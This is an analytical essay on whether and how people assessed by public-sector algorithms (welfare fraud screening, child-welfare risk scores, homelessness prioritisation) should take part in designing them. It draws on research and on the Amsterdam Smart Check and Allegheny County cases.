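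Of Himmelreich's five objections, this one has the best evidence, much of it from people who favour participation. Researchers who ran participatory projects mostly attributed their projects' limits to a lack of time and money. Sieber, Brandusescu and colleagues (2024), in *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?*, add that citizens find it harder to take part because AI is opaque, keeps changing and demands a lot of resources. The objection is strongest against frequent, unpaid workshops. If funded, an association of claimants with paid staff would spare most of its members the meetings.

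### Blind spots and the wrong remedy

Himmelreich calls wider participation "morally myopic", because the public overlooks some moral problems and the process creates others. For instance, a panel of parents who had been investigated might focus more on false accusations than on a child whom nobody reports. The child-welfare workshops may have overlooked such children, since they included few former foster children.

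A deliberative mini-public may reduce the problem. Organisers choose people at random, give them information and time to discuss it, and use moderators to keep the discussion fair. Lin cites studies suggesting that such groups can overcome individual biases and find more comprehensive solutions to social injustices. In 2019, Britain's National Institute for Health Research asked two citizens' juries how to balance an AI system's accuracy against its explainability. The research on mini-publics is encouraging, but most of it concerns other subjects. Lin also asks who chooses the questions and whether anyone will act on the answers, so those who already set the agenda could keep that power.

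Experts could check for oversights as well. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes a mixed approach in which members of the public say which reasons matter, and experts then add any they missed or veto particular ones. Adding reasons seems harmless, but a veto would give experts back some of the power that participation was supposed to share.

Himmelreich's remaining objection is that participation is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt calls for it, such as discriminatory hiring software. According to Lin, this argument relies mainly on two ideas of democracy, as competitive elections and as the fair counting of preferences. Both allow unjust results, since a majority can vote for a discriminatory system and majority rule can shut out the people the reform was meant to help.

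Wielinga and Buijsman agree that majority voting is not enough. They want affected groups, especially oppressed ones, to have representatives, and they want decision-makers to give those representatives' views due weight. They expect such a process to help correct unjust algorithms, but they call this only plausible and acknowledge that there may be better ways.

A policy brief from the research institute Data & Society (2023) reports evidence from several fields that participation can improve a programme, or lead to the rejection of one that a community did not want. However, the brief limits this claim to participation "done right", which makes the claim hard to disprove, because any failure can count as participation done wrong.

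Wielinga and Buijsman's main argument is that institutions owe people a hearing as part of treating them as equals. This argument doesn't depend on results, although they also cite evidence that people care about being heard. In a 2019 experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, participants found an algorithm's division of goods fairer when they could discuss and change it, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Explaining how the algorithm divided the goods did not make it seem fairer.

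The participants may have realised that the algorithm had already found the best division, as Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge. The experiment also gave people real control over the outcome, which participatory projects seldom do. It is therefore weak evidence for consultation, and it suggests why participation-washing can work. Data & Society acknowledges the risk of participation-washing in *Participation, Agency, and Algorithmic Accountability*, even though the project promotes participation.

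The philosophical dispute is still open. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but accept that democratising AI may well have drawbacks.

### Making administrations more democratic

Himmelreich opposes leaving AI to companies and engineers. His alternative to more public participation is to improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive parts of government, which carry out collective decisions. In a welfare office, this might mean that the council must approve a scoring system before the office buys it, and that officials must later defend its results in public.

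This has two advantages over a workshop. It could protect claimants who never attend a meeting, and it deals directly with the Dutch problem of civil servants making political choices by themselves. But claimants still depend on politicians who may have little reason to care about them.

*Democratizing AI in public administration* (2025) considers the same kind of office and reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that deepening inequality, particularly among vulnerable people, is overshadowing AI's promise of efficiency, and calls for "maximum feasible participation", a phrase from the US anti-poverty law of 1964.

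A city can combine legislation with public input. San Francisco's Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance, which Lin discusses, banned facial recognition in policing. It also states that officials should decide on surveillance technology only after seeking meaningful public input and giving it significant weight. Because elected politicians passed the ban, it did not depend on a developer's goodwill. Residents still had a part in later decisions.

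### Elected bodies and small panels

An official could argue that voters choose a city council to act for everybody, including the taxpayers who fund benefits and the victims of crime, while a panel of fifteen claimants represents far fewer people. The official could add that if the panel blocks an algorithm, caseworkers will go on making the decisions, and their decisions may be worse than the algorithm's.

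Some advocates of participation accept part of this argument. Birhane and colleagues write that democratic institutions and laws are the better place to settle some values and norms, especially where the state enforces the law by coercion. Much of what assessing institutions do involves such coercion. A child-protection agency, for example, can take a child away. But they ask for stronger forms of legitimacy in these cases, and an agency can't meet that demand by citing an election if the elected council never discussed the algorithm.

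The Dutch study suggests that this happens, so the claim that elected bodies have already spoken for everyone is sometimes false. Even when a council does vote, the people an algorithm assesses may be a small minority of the electorate. In one survey about welfare algorithms, claimants and non-claimants wanted different things, and non-claimants were poor at guessing what claimants wanted. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that a system ordered by an elected government does not dominate people, as they define domination, but they argue on principle that it can still oppress those whose views the government did not hear.

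People who live with a system know things that officials do not, as Denver's residents and the unhoused people consulted about a homelessness algorithm showed. These cases are good evidence for consulting the people assessed, but they don't show that those people should make the final decision, which officials could still make after listening to them.

Human decisions can also be unfair or wrong. Dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue distributed food much less evenly than the algorithm did, and human reviewers of legal documents made serious errors. Anyone who rejects an algorithm should therefore ask what will replace it. This applies to the claimants' representatives in Amsterdam who objected to Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications.

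But people who make this argument often lack the evidence they need. They would have to test the caseworkers and the algorithm on similar cases, by a standard that the people assessed helped choose. Deciding not to deploy an algorithm also doesn't have to mean keeping the old process. Participants in the child-welfare workshops, for example, had alternatives of their own.

### Whom a participant speaks for

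A claimant on a panel may speak for all claimants, for those with similar problems or only for herself. Wielinga and Buijsman borrow three tests of a representative from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin: whether those represented accept her, whether she resembles them, and whether she advances their interests. The tests can conflict. Claimants may elect someone they accept but who is unusually confident and well connected, while a lottery may pick someone more typical whom nobody chose.

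Elected councillors also have difficulty representing people on benefits, since they may have little in common with them. Wielinga and Buijsman conclude that representation is a problem for every indirect form of government, and they do not claim to solve it. The problem is therefore not unique to panels, but any particular panel may still be unrepresentative.

It is also unclear whether participants should mirror the general public. *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024) examines a programme in which OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to influence AI. The paper lists "publics should be representative" among the programme's largely unspoken assumptions. For a welfare algorithm, a perfect cross-section of a city might include only a few claimants, who would again be outnumbered.

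Who should participate depends partly on why anyone deserves a say, which a survey can't settle. Under one principle in democratic theory, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say. That would include taxpayers and possible victims of crime as well as the people being assessed. A narrower principle includes only those whom the decision-maker can coerce, which favours the claimant who could lose a payment over the taxpayer who funds it.

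How much a panel's lack of a mandate matters depends on what the panel can do. A parent who explains how an investigation works from the inside is giving evidence, which doesn't require a mandate. If the panel has binding authority, other people must live with its decision and can reasonably ask who chose it. The problem is therefore harder for supporters of deeper participation than for supporters of consultation. An association whose members elect its officers and can remove them would have a stronger mandate than a panel picked by the agency.

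### Doubts about the design workshop

Such an association is close to what supporters of outside authority want. Like Himmelreich, they doubt that design workshops make an algorithm legitimate. Maas and Moreno Inglés distrust these workshops because participants depend on the developers' will, which they regard as domination. Himmelreich doubts that AI needs a separate democratic process. Both sides look to institutions that exist before and after the project, but Himmelreich would strengthen the administration, while Maas and Moreno Inglés would strengthen the people it assesses.

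Moving the decision to such an institution may not be enough. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that institutions have become very good at documenting what communities tell them without letting it limit what they do, and that legal arrangements for participation also fail to deliver the accountability they promise. If so, an agency could carefully record a council's questions without changing its plans, much as it does with comments from a workshop.

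## Whether the interests can be reconciled at all

An agency that records people's comments and changes nothing may be ignoring them, but some requests are also much harder to meet than others. If a claimant thinks a welfare office opens too many investigations, the office can change that setting and keep the system's purpose. Discussion can often settle this kind of dispute because each side can give a little. It is less likely to work when a claimant wants the office to look for people it has underpaid instead of people it has overpaid, because that would change the system's purpose, and one side may have to give up its reason for wanting the system.

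### When to investigate a claimant

Suppose a welfare office's algorithm estimates the probability *p* that the office is overpaying someone by mistake. (The figures here are invented.) An investigation costs the office €200 and recovers €2,000 if there is an error. If there is no error, the investigation costs the claimant €600 in delayed payments, lost working time and stress.

The office also has to decide how much weight, *w*, to give the claimant's loss relative to its own money. At *w* = 0 the loss doesn't count, and at *w* = 1 a claimant's euro counts as much as the office's. A weight of 2 might be reasonable for people with very little money, since they feel a loss more.

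An investigation is worthwhile if the expected recovery is greater than the two costs together:

2,000*p* > 200 + 600*w*(1 − *p*)

The last term includes 1 − *p* because only claimants without an error suffer the €600 loss. Moving everything with *p* to the left gives *p*(2,000 + 600*w*) > 200 + 600*w*, so the office should investigate when

*p* > (200 + 600*w*) / (2,000 + 600*w*)

| Weight on the claimant's loss | Investigate above | A claim with a 25% chance of error |
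|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | Investigate |
| 1 | 31% | Leave alone |
| 2 | 44% | Leave alone |

For the claim in the last column, the office would spend €200 to recover €500 on average, a gain of €300. But there is a 75% chance that the claimant loses €600 for nothing, an average loss of €450. If both sides' money counts equally, the investigation does €150 more harm than good.

The office and its claimants could disagree about several of these numbers. They can test the probabilities by checking a random sample of claims. Claimants probably know more than the office about what an investigation costs them, so the €600 figure might rise once officials hear how a delayed payment led to missed rent. The weight is a value judgement, but it can be set between the two sides' preferred values. A compromise at *w* = 0.5, for example, would put the threshold at 22%, and a vote like the one in WeBuildAI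 could produce such a weight.

The formula leaves out other disagreements. The €2,000 is included as pure gain, although a claimant who made an honest mistake has to pay it. There is no term for people the office has underpaid. The threshold stays below 100% however large *w* becomes, so no value of *w* is equivalent to not scoring claimants at all.

### Inferring the weights from the decisions

Offices rarely publish a weight like this, but anyone who knows the threshold and the costs can calculate it. In the example, a threshold of *t* implies *w* = (2,000*t* − 200) / (600(1 − *t*)). An office that investigates everyone above 20% is acting as if a claimant's euro were worth about 42 cents. A 5% threshold gives a negative weight, which would mean that the office counts harm to innocent claimants as a benefit. More likely, the office is pursuing something the formula leaves out, such as deterring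 fraud, or has overestimated how much it will recover.

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, turn this reasoning into a general measure of power. They argue that the usual tests of fairness take the institution's goal for granted. These tests check whether an algorithm treats people of equal "merit" equally, but they define merit as whatever the institution cares about, such as a worker's productivity. An employer that predicted productivity perfectly and cared only about profit would pass by definition.

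Kasy and Abebe ask who gets to choose the goal. They look for the weights on different people's welfare under which an institution's actual decisions would be optimal, and treat those weights as one measure of each person's social power.

For example, suppose extra advising costs a college €100 per student and is worth €200 to a full-time student and €400 to a part-time one, but the college offers it only to full-time students. Advising full-time students makes sense only if the college values a euro of benefit to them at 50 cents or more (100/200). Refusing part-time students makes sense only if it values a euro of benefit to them at 25 cents or less (100/400). The college is therefore favouring full-time students by at least two to one, even if it never meant to.

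Better predictions don't correct such weights. Kasy and Abebe used data on COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending, to simulate a version that predicted perfectly who would reoffend within two years. This version fully satisfied their main fairness test, but the estimated average time in jail rose from 44 days to 57, and the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles grew from 25 days to 60. These estimates rely on the assumption, which Kasy and Abebe acknowledge is strong, that the available data captured everything that influenced both the scores and the time in jail.

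Inferring weights from decisions has a similar weakness, because it assumes the institution understood the effects of its choices. A college that wrongly believed advising was useless to part-time students would appear not to care about them. A staff shortage or a legal restriction could create the same impression.

*(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) also estimates the values consistent with a policy's observed decisions, and aims to help bring future policies closer to their stated goals by making those values visible. Claimants could use such an estimate, because they could more easily challenge a finding that the office counts their losses at 42 cents in the euro than a general assurance that it balances everyone's interests. But the office would still decide whether to change the weight.

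### What claimants want from a faster decision

Surveys can test whether people assessed by an algorithm would choose different settings for it than everyone else would. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about AI that decides welfare claims faster than public servants but wrongly rejects more of them.

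In the first of three studies, the AI took one to six weeks off an eight-week wait and made 5 to 30% more wrongful rejections. Participants rated each of the 36 combinations from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some answered from their own perspective and others from the other group's. The British study used a similar design for Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, with smaller ranges of speed and error.

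| | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 (20% claimants) | 1,462 (48% claimants) |
| Extra wrongful rejections people would accept to save a week | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| How much lower claimants rated the AI than non-claimants did | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
| How far non-claimants overestimated claimants' ratings | 6.4 points | 4.2 points |
| How far claimants underestimated non-claimants' ratings | 4.8 points | 0.9 points (not statistically significant) |

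The two groups are six points apart on a 100-point scale, a small gap that seems open to compromise. However, an average of everyone's opinions would be closer to the larger group's view. In the US sample, where a fifth of people were claimants, the average would lie about one point from the non-claimants' view and nearly five from the claimants'.

Claimants also cannot rely on other people to represent their views. In the British study, non-claimants overestimated how much claimants would accept the AI, even though they were paid 3p for each prediction within five points of the claimants' average. The incentive was weak, since nobody could earn more than 60p from 20 predictions. However, Dong and colleagues also found no credible evidence that non-claimants predicted better if they had claimed other benefits before, knew claimants or expected to claim soon. An office therefore has reason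 to ask current claimants directly, even if its own staff have experience of poverty.

Some British participants learned that claimants could appeal to a public servant, a possible compromise that would let the office keep the AI while protecting people from its mistakes. They believed that claimants had this right, but the information had no statistically significant effect on their preferences. *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), the Max Planck Society's summary of the research, says that the information slightly increased trust, which makes the result sound more positive than the paper does. People might value an appeal more after a real rejection than they do in a survey.

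In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems. Claimants and non-claimants gave similar weight to wrongful rejections, but claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did. An office that presents faster decisions as the main benefit for claimants may therefore overestimate how much they value speed.

Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may have other priorities that non-claimants don't recognise. The surveys could not identify these because they covered only speed and accuracy. The objections may also go beyond speed and accuracy. When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant, British participants as a whole still slightly preferred the public servant, with an average rating of 45 out of 100.

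### People who wanted the algorithm but disagreed about its values

People who share an aim may still disagree about an algorithm's settings. For *Power Dynamics and Value Conflicts in Designing and Maintaining Socio-Technical Algorithmic Processes*, Park, Karahalios and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 members of their own research community, which studies how people use computers. The community selects student volunteers for its conferences with a partly random algorithm that gives some applicants better odds. The organisers then adjust the results to reflect the community's values and to make sure the volunteers can do the work.

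Participants saw the algorithm as a check on the organisers, which shows that people with less power do not always want less automation. A student who knows none of the organisers might well prefer a weighted lottery to their judgement. The check is only partial, though, because the organisers can still adjust the results.

Park and colleagues then asked participants to help design the algorithm. The participants could not agree on which values it should prioritise, or even on what should count as a value. They disagreed even though they belonged to one professional community, presumably all wanted a well-run conference, and faced far lower stakes than in a child-protection case. If they couldn't reach a consensus, a welfare office and its claimants are unlikely to reach one just by talking.

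Stakeholders may not need a consensus, because people who disagree about values can still accept a vote or a negotiated rule. Participants suggested "value transparency", which means explaining why a decision was made more than how. That could help an unsuccessful applicant accept the result, but it would do less for a parent who understands an agency's reasons but disagrees with them.

### What families asked for

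Open-ended workshops let people ask for things that a survey leaves out. In *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019) held workshops on child-welfare algorithms with 83 people, including families, agency employees and service providers. They found that participants' discomfort with algorithms came partly from general distrust of the existing system. They suggested more transparency and better communication, which an agency could provide without changing its algorithm or its aims.

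Stapleton and colleagues, who also asked whether agencies should use predictive models at all, heard more radical requests. Of the 32 participants who answered their survey, 19 disagreed that current models would improve outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. Their requests included the following:

| Kind of request | Examples | What the agency would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Change a setting | Leave out postcodes and demographic details; test for racial bias before and after launch; never fully automate a decision | A different version of the same tool |
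| Change the aim | Use the data to evaluate the agency, its staff and the people who report families; look for families' strengths; direct help to families instead of investigating them | A tool with another purpose, possibly one that exposes the agency's own failures |
| Don't deploy | Hire and train staff better and give them fewer cases; change the laws on reporting; give the money to families | No predictive model |

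The participants also wanted families to have more control over the agency's policy, data and technology. That request doesn't fit any of the three rows, because it concerns who decides rather than what they decide.

Even a request about settings can express a deeper objection. One parent asked for postcodes to be removed, a small technical change, and explained that it was unfair to expect her to have a child-protection case because many of her neighbours had had one. That argument applies to most of what a predictive model does, since it makes predictions about each family from what happened to others with similar records. Deleting only the postcodes would therefore not resolve her objection.

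Stapleton and colleagues think their participants suggested ways to limit the harm because they knew agencies were unlikely to stop using the models. If so, a long list of requested improvements does not mean that people accept the system, though an agency that asks only for improvements could easily misread it that way.

Requests to change the aim can be just as hard to satisfy. The head of one private agency, who had grown up in foster care, said that six open cases on a family's record meant the system had failed to help six times. The same records could therefore be used to evaluate the agency. Others wanted models to direct help to families, but several feared that accepting help would bring more surveillance. An administrator suggested replacing "high risk" with "high need", but other participants said they would be uncomfortable with any label from a model. They did not think a kinder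 purpose was enough if the same agency could still use the information to investigate them.

Opinions varied among workers and among parents. The four participants in one workshop, all child-welfare workers, agreed that abolishing the system would be best, although two would keep the predictive tools. One parent wanted the opposite, a reformed agency without the tools. Several other parents strongly criticised the agency but wanted it made much smaller, not abolished. A negotiation with one seat for families and one for workers would leave out much of this disagreement.

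Stapleton and colleagues gave participants almost the same short survey before and after the discussions and found no significant change in their views. This is weak evidence about what a real negotiation could achieve, because the sessions lasted about 90 minutes and the researchers tried not to influence anyone. But it does suggest that explaining how a model works will not by itself win over people who oppose it.

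### Tell people less, or do less

An agency could interpret one request from the earlier workshops in two very different ways. According to Chouldechova's (2020) slides from a talk on that research, *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*, participants approved of offering young mothers support such as home visits. But they saw the offer as a threat when it told a mother that women like her had a one in five chance of losing their child, and they were "wholly opposed" to any mention of a statistical tool.

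An agency could treat this as advice about communication, keep the tool and stop mentioning it. Mothers would then have a score they knew nothing about, like Centennial's students. Or the agency could conclude that participants wanted the home visits without the tool, perhaps offered to every young mother. The first interpretation is much more convenient for the agency, which is a good reason to ask participants what they meant.

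The difference between the two child-welfare studies suggests that people's requests depend heavily on what researchers ask. Only the later workshops invited people to reject the models, and only that study concluded that agencies should not use them. Chouldechova co-wrote both papers, so the researchers' politics probably don't fully explain the difference. But distrust of the system came up in both studies.

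### Conflicts among the people assessed

Sometimes the people an algorithm assesses also compete with one another. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes a US county where the available housing could serve fewer than half of the people who were homeless, leaving more than a thousand people a year without it. For over two years, an algorithm had helped decide who got priority for that housing.

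It estimates each applicant's chances of three events over the next 12 months without housing: more than four emergency-room visits, a publicly funded hospital stay for mental illness, and a jail booking. The resulting score, from 1 to 10, determines the applicant's place on the waiting lists. A person who avoids hospitals and the police might therefore get a low score despite being in serious danger.

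The county could choose different outcomes to predict, which would be a change of setting if everybody agreed that housing should go to those at greatest risk. But hospital stays and jail bookings also cost public money, so an applicant might suspect that the county wanted to save money as much as to prevent harm. A disagreement over which outcomes to predict would then be a disagreement about aims.

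However, choosing different outcomes doesn't create another home. If a new formula moves one applicant up the list, it moves someone else down, so two homeless people can have opposite interests whatever the formula. Removing the algorithm wouldn't end the conflict, because the county would still have to choose between them. The county had previously relied mainly on a questionnaire with very personal questions, including whether applicants had exchanged sex for money, and worried that answering them could retraumatise people. Only more housing would satisfy everyone, and neither a design team nor its participants can supply that.

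Kuo and colleagues used comic strips to take each participant through eight stages, from defining the problem to getting feedback on the finished system. A blank panel invited participants to suggest their own design before they saw what the county had done. The researchers met people one at a time and passed ideas between the groups anonymously, so an unhoused person did not have to criticise the system in front of a county worker. People who knew nothing about AI gave specific criticism of the system's objective, data, model and use, so an institution can't justify limiting people to minor settings by claiming that they wouldn't understand the rest.

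### Residents with their hands on the settings

Haque, Saxena and colleagues (2024) built a crime map in Milwaukee that gave users direct control of its algorithm's settings. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* describes their tests of the map with 39 community members, 14 technical experts and seven law-enforcement officers. The software spreads each recorded crime over the surrounding area, adds up the results and shows where they are densest. Users could change settings such as how far the software spread each crime. A narrower spread makes local detail more prominent.

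Community members and technical experts were more inclined to adjust the controls and compare maps, while officers often accepted the first map they saw. Community members learned from using the tool that its hotspots were only estimates and moved when they changed the settings.

The groups then criticised different things. Officers wanted the map to show district boundaries and relationships between crimes, which would make it more useful for their existing work. Technical experts pointed out how much depended on the analyst's choices. Community members questioned why the police should have such a tool at all.

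Control over the settings did not resolve their disagreement about the aim. It may even have strengthened the disagreement, since people who had just watched the hotspots move had less reason to treat them as facts. But the map was used to assess places, not individuals, and the community members were not necessarily people the police had stopped.

### How far small samples go

These studies cannot show how many people hold each view. In Stapleton and colleagues' survey, 59% of the 32 respondents doubted the models. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 42% to 76%, and the uncertainty is greater because they weren't. The studies also share authors, since Chouldechova and two other researchers worked on both the later child-welfare study and the homelessness study.

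Even small studies can disprove a claim that everyone agrees. If an agency says that it and its families share an aim and need only work out the details, a few well-documented objections to that aim are enough to disprove it. Interviews also give people's reasons, which help an agency distinguish parents who would accept a better model from those who would reject any model.

The large welfare surveys have the opposite limitation. They show fairly precisely how much claimants and non-claimants differ over speed and errors, but participants could not propose another use for the data or ask the government to spend the money on claimants instead. A survey of the same size could offer claimants those options alongside a better threshold. If most of them chose the threshold, a welfare office could settle much of the dispute by negotiation, but if most wanted a different aim or no algorithm, one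 side would have to prevail over the other.

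## What happened when the people assessed objected

In 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates told Amsterdam to abandon an algorithm for screening welfare applications, but the city carried on with it. Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, held meetings about a tool that scores families reported to a child-welfare hotline, and then launched the tool. Both governments asked for people's views and published accounts of what they heard, so readers can check what the objections changed.

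### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to investigators, who may ask for bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. This can delay the payment. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

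The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's initial decision about whom to investigate. Officials projected it would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection. They also knew how badly such a project could go. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, and resigned over the scandal in 2021.

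The developers trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations to identify which details of an application tended to go with serious errors. It calculated a risk score from 15 variables, including the applicant's assets, any previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as details that could stand in for ethnicity, such as postcodes.

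Past investigations are a risky source of training data. If caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to rate that group as more likely to commit fraud. The city therefore set a fairness test, under which wrongful investigations should fall equally on different groups.

### The council's advice to stop

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council had up to 15 members, made up of benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, and could advise the city even unasked. The city could ignore the advice, which puts the council on the placation rung of Arnstein's ladder.

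Officials first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021. The members were still unconvinced after two more meetings, and in March 2022 they formally advised the city to stop. The city's own summary on openresearch.amsterdam lists three objections. The members thought it was discriminatory to treat variables such as year of birth as signs of fraud, and disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregular applications. They also objected to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

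In its letter, the council put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%. When fraud is that rare, even a fairly accurate model will flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a model caught 80% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flagged 10% of honest ones (both rates are invented). Out of 1,600 applications, 48 would be fraudulent. The model would flag 38 of those, along with 155 honest ones, so four in five of the people it flagged would be innocent. This shows why a more accurate model might not have satisfied the council. It doesn't prove the council right, since the city also wanted to find serious errors that weren't fraud, and caseworkers faced the same low rate.

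The developers reduced the number of variables, removed age and took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly, but they continued the project. The council ended its involvement about six months after the first presentation. Paul de Koning, who managed the later pilot, told the journalists that the whole council was never going to support Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. If he was right, further meetings would have been pointless, and the city had to decide whether the council's refusal should affect the project.

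### From the pilot to the stop

Two months after the council's advice, the city's analysts tested the first model and found it heavily biased. They also ran the same test on their caseworkers, which institutions rarely do.

| Who made the decision | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model, May 2022 | Non-Dutch nationals and men |
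| Corrected model, before the pilot | Neither Dutch nor non-Dutch nationals |
| Model in the 2023 pilot | Dutch nationals and women |

The first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. To correct this, the developers gave less weight in training to past cases in which a non-Western applicant had made a significant error, and more weight to similar cases involving Western applicants. In internal tests, this removed the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the model appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

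Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, was not reassured. He pointed out that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Checking every such combination would be hard.

The elected city council heard about the pilot only in March 2023, about a year after the Participation Council rejected the project. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt the council was "being informed" and had no vote. This weakens any claim that Amsterdam's voters had already approved Smart Check through their representatives.

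The pilot began that spring and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned, this time against Dutch nationals and women. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a bias the city had not checked for. De Koning and some colleagues wanted about another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023.

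The elected city council agreed to end the project on 17 April 2024. By then the Participation Council, which had objected first, no longer existed. The city had discontinued it as of 2024, but does not connect that decision with Smart Check.

### Two accounts of the result

The city and the journalists disagree about whether Smart Check outperformed caseworkers. According to the city's summary, the system "appeared to perform better than the old method" and wrongly flagged fewer people. The journalists found that it flagged more applicants than intended and was no better than a caseworker at picking out those who needed a closer look.

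Some of this could be a difference in measurement. Suppose caseworkers flag 100 people, 55 of them wrongly, and a model flags 120, 63 of them wrongly. The model's share of mistakes is lower (52.5% instead of 55%), but eight more innocent people are sent to investigators. The city might call this a success, because its stated goal was to reduce the proportion of false positives. But that wouldn't explain why the journalists found no improvement in accuracy. Their account is more convincing, because they obtained several versions of the model and data from the pilot, while the city's summary gives no figures. The city also accepts the most important finding, that it could not rule out discrimination.

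The city and the journalists also differ on what participation achieved. The city says it played "a crucial role", because the council identified variables that could lead to discrimination and the council's concerns matched those that later ended the project. In the journalists' account, the city made some changes and then overrode the council on the main question.

Groot Wassink said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would have rightly criticised him. If the pilot had shown no bias, he would not have had that reason to stop. The council's objections about personal data and democratic control would still have applied, but the city had already gone ahead despite them.

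The council therefore got the result it wanted, and its warning about discrimination proved correct, but this is weak evidence that its advice caused the stop. The advice may have helped indirectly, because a written warning from claimants' representatives, and another from de Zwart in early November 2023, would have made the pilot's results harder for an elected official to excuse.

### Back to the caseworkers

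Stopping Smart Check also meant returning to caseworkers whose decisions, by the city's own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the project, said the choice was "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

This criticism is fair when applied to the city but weaker when applied to the council. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had always called the existing process discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, constant demands for paperwork, and officials' distrust of claimants. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to look for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. They were all asking the city to pursue a different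 aim, and a consultation about Smart Check's variables was a poor place to do that.

The project did give the city useful measurements of its caseworkers' bias, which it took because it needed something to compare the model with. People who want an algorithm removed may still want to keep such measurements.

### The Allegheny screening tool

Allegheny County has used its Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports a concern about a child, such as neglect, hotline staff decide whether to "screen in" the report, which means investigating the family. Staff don't use the tool to decide about the most serious allegations, because state law requires an immediate investigation of those.

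According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the first version of the tool used more than 100 predictors for each child, from data that included jail bookings and publicly funded mental health care. It estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and the chance of another report within two years if it did not. The tool turned these estimates into scores from 1 to 20, and staff saw the highest score for any child in the report. A second version, introduced in 2018, dropped the prediction of another report.

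The highest foster-care scores triggered a "mandatory" investigation, but supervisors could override it. Under the first version, they investigated only 61% of the families in the mandatory category, compared with 31% of those with low scores. The county later made not investigating the default for some low-scoring reports in which every child was at least seven. Supervisors regularly override the defaults in both directions, according to the department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

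### Six meetings

The county's FAQ includes a question about whether the local community was involved in the decision to use the tool. In its answer, the county describes six meetings. Three were held early in the project to collect feedback from "key external stakeholders and funders". The other three were open community meetings to discuss the work so far, the timetable and the results. The county invited more than 30 groups to these, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union. It says feedback influenced the project, but it does not claim that anyone at the meetings helped decide whether to have a tool.

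Attendees included advocacy groups, service providers, court staff and "consumer groups", according to a process evaluation by the consultants Hornby Zeller Associates, which the county included in *Developing Predictive Risk Models* (2019). The consumer groups may have included parents the county had investigated, but the evaluation doesn't specify.

The consultants reported that stakeholders "overwhelmingly applauded" the county's openness, but they interviewed only a dozen people after the launch. Half worked in the county's child-welfare office, and the rest came from service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and the family court. The family court judge supported the tool and said that she could not assess the algorithm herself but had confidence in the people who presented it. The interviews are reasonable evidence of how professionals reacted, but they provide almost no evidence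 of how families reacted.

People at the meetings asked whether the tool would collect new data about families. Presenters replied that it used only data the county already had. Participants also discussed whether it might maintain or worsen "racial or socioeconomic disparities". The presenters hoped that more consistent decisions would leave less room for staff biases. The county later left race out of the model, partly because including it did not make the predictions significantly more accurate.

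The county's account omits the objection that the tool treats poverty itself as a sign of danger to a child. It includes a similar question about socioeconomic disparities, but officials could answer that by checking whether poor families get higher scores than they should. A more accurate score would not satisfy someone who thinks the county should respond to poverty with money instead of an investigation. The county's answers discuss public benefits only in terms of the model's weights. For 45% of families, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families had without them. This finding corrects the idea that claiming benefits always counts against a family, but it doesn't address whether the county should use such information at all.

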